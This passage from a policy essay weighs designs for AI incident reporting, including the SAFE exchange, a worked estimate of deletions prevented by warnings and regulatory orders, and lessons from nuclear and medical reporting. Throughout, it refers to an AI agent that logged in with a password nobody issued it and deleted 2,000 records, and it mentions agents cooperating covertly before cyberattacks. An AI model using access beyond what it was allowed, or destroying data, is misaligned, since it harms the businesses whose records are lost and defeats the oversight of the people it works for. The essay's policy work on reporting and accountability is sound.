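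A newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), tries to fix some of these gaps. An alliance of more than 120 organisations, including NVIDIA, published a draft plan for it in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, SAFE would accept confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations, and publish reusable tests and detection rules. For the password incident, it could give every business a rule that flags an agent logging in with a password nobody issued to it. No single company could control SAFE's findings. Like the Forum, SAFE would focus on learning and leave enforcement to others.

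### How much would an order add?

A calculation shows when the missing power matters. Suppose each of the three rivals' agents causes one deletion every ten days until the rival fixes the problem. If nobody warns the rivals for 70 days, Manifold's median time to disclosure, their agents cause 21 deletions in total.

A warning on day 5 arrives after an average of 1.5 deletions. If two rivals fix the problem at once, the third causes another 6.5 over the remaining 65 days, for a total of 8. If a regulator also orders the third to fix it on day 30, the total falls to 4. The table adds the case in which only one rival heeds the warning:

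| | Two of three rivals act on the warning | One of three acts |
|---|---|---|
| No warning for 70 days | 21 deletions | 21 deletions |
| Warning on day 5 | 8 | 14.5 |
| Warning on day 5, order on day 30 | 4 | 6.5 |

When most rivals follow advice, the warning prevents 13 deletions and the order only 4 more. When most ignore advice, the warning prevents 6.5 and the order another 8. If an industry exchange warned two member companies on day 1 and both acted, there would be about 7 deletions, slightly fewer than with the public warning on day 5, even though the third company would never hear about the problem.

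These rates are invented, and the calculation leaves out customers who protect themselves. It still shows that anyone choosing between the designs most needs to know how many developers follow advice they are free to ignore, which nobody has measured for AI.

### Safeguards against steering, and what they cost

Developers are less afraid to report when the clearinghouse's host is separate from the regulator. Wei and Heim add that regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make their own work look bad. But formal separation may not be enough. NIST has no enforcement powers, yet it belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also administers export controls, and developers remember that the government used those controls on Anthropic's Fable 5. Separation also slows the response when a danger calls for an order, because the host must first explain the problem to a regulator that hasn't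 heard about it.

Limits on how reports may be used address the fear more directly. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The law has to specify whether officials may use a report as a lead, as well as whether they may use it as evidence. These limits offer little protection if a prosecutor can read a developer's report and then demand the same facts from the developer. Barring prosecutors from doing either would protect developers more, but it may make it harder for the company that lost its records to hold anyone responsible.

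Using several taxonomies side by side keeps one office from defining the problem through its choice of categories. Someone could label the password incident a failure of control over the agent, a security breach, or human error by whoever left the password in a file. The first label suggests retraining the agent, and the last suggests removing passwords from files. Dixon and Frase want a single authoritative classification instead, and medical reporting is a good example in their favor. American states adopted a list of serious medical incidents in different ways, which made it difficult to build a national dataset.

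A body could get most of both benefits by standardizing which facts reports record and leaving the labels open. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, argues for near-miss reports that record the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it, and its effects. Those five items don't commit anyone to a theory of the cause, and analysts could add several sets of labels later. But at ten minutes each, labelling 30,000 incidents under one more scheme would take 5,000 hours of staff time, or nearly three people working for a year.

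Publishing methods with results lets a developer judge a warning for itself, and disagree with it. If the clearinghouse discloses that its alert about passwords rests on 20 reports, and that staff have seen logs for only five of them, a developer whose agents work differently can reasonably decide to wait for more evidence. Secret criteria have the opposite effect, since companies have to guess what officials want. The White House has announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but is not releasing it publicly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. However, writing up methods for publication slows an urgent alert, and publishing a test makes it easier to train for. A clearinghouse also can't publish details it never receives. In Manifold's collection, only 24% of incidents came with a full root cause, and 12% with the exact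 model and version.

A clearinghouse that refuses to rank developers doesn't reward them for finding fewer of their own incidents, but it gives customers less information. A business choosing between two coding agents, for example, would not learn which one misuses passwords more often. A clearinghouse that never names companies also gives up the benefits of publicity, which has improved conduct in other industries. It could reasonably name a company once an incident was already public, since withholding the name would no longer protect anyone, and still refuse to rank companies.

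Outsiders can check whether the staff keep to all these rules, but they would need to see private emails and meeting notes as well as published alerts, because an official who wants to pressure a developer is unlikely to do so publicly. ARI's blueprint includes some checks of this kind, such as rotating examiners, limits on their moving to jobs at the companies they examine, and a review by Congress's auditors before the law expires after nine years. For a clearinghouse, a review every few months would catch patterns of pressure without delaying any alert. However, more people would see confidential reports, which might lead developers to put less in them.

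### Do learning and accountability need separate systems?

Wei and Heim claim that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability. This is convincing for voluntary reports, but in nuclear power a single regulator collects compulsory reports for both purposes.

American nuclear plants must report incidents to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. According to Ortega, this includes incidents that harmed nobody. In 2024, for example, the operator of a Connecticut plant reported that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. The Commission studies such incidents, changes its safety rules in response to some of them, and can enforce those rules.

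The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has an advantage that no AI regulator has. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it placed at least two inspectors at every plant, so an operator would have to hide a failure from people who work there. Ortega describes the rules but not how frank the operators' reports are, so this doesn't prove that the reports leave nothing out. But it suggests that combining the two purposes does the most damage when the authority depends on the company to reveal what happened.

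AI developers are in that position today because only they can read the logs that contain the best evidence, so Wei and Heim's claim probably holds for AI for now. ARI's standing teams of examiners could change this, but they would also bring the close and frequent contact that makes companies in other industries treat advice as an order.

### Can so few developers sustain two systems?

Even a small field can produce more than enough reports to occupy two offices. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most with no known real-world harm, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios. OpenAI said it was reviewing its own incidents in order of their effect on outsiders, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue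 AI agents did more than first thought*.

Other fields run several systems at once, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's three for power plants, research reactors and facilities that handle nuclear fuel. However, too many parallel systems can interfere with one another. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, spread across 22 agencies and sometimes duplicating one another. A developer should not have to fill in two long forms during an emergency.

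A single form in two parts would avoid most of the duplication. The first part would record the facts, such as the date, the agent's version, the password it used and the 2,000 deleted records, and would go to both the regulator and the clearinghouse. The second part would explain why the incident happened and what the engineers had known beforehand, and would go only to the clearinghouse. The regulator could still investigate, but it might take weeks to find out about the training exercises on its own.

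Even then, the small number of companies would weaken the separation. Once the clearinghouse warned everyone about the exercises, a prosecutor could ask each frontier developer whether it had bought them. A law can keep the second part of the form out of court, but officials would still know about the public alert, so developers' documents would be better protected than the secrets in them.

Staffing is the other constraint, and it would be harder to solve than funding. The voluntary hub's estimated $10–25 million a year is modest for a federal programme. Croxton and colleagues put the 2024 funding for CISA's compulsory cyber-incident scheme at $73.9 million. But both offices and the developers would compete for people who can read a model's logs and explain why it used a password. The two offices could share the clerks who receive the forms, but an analyst who worked for both would pass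 the developer's explanation directly to the regulator.
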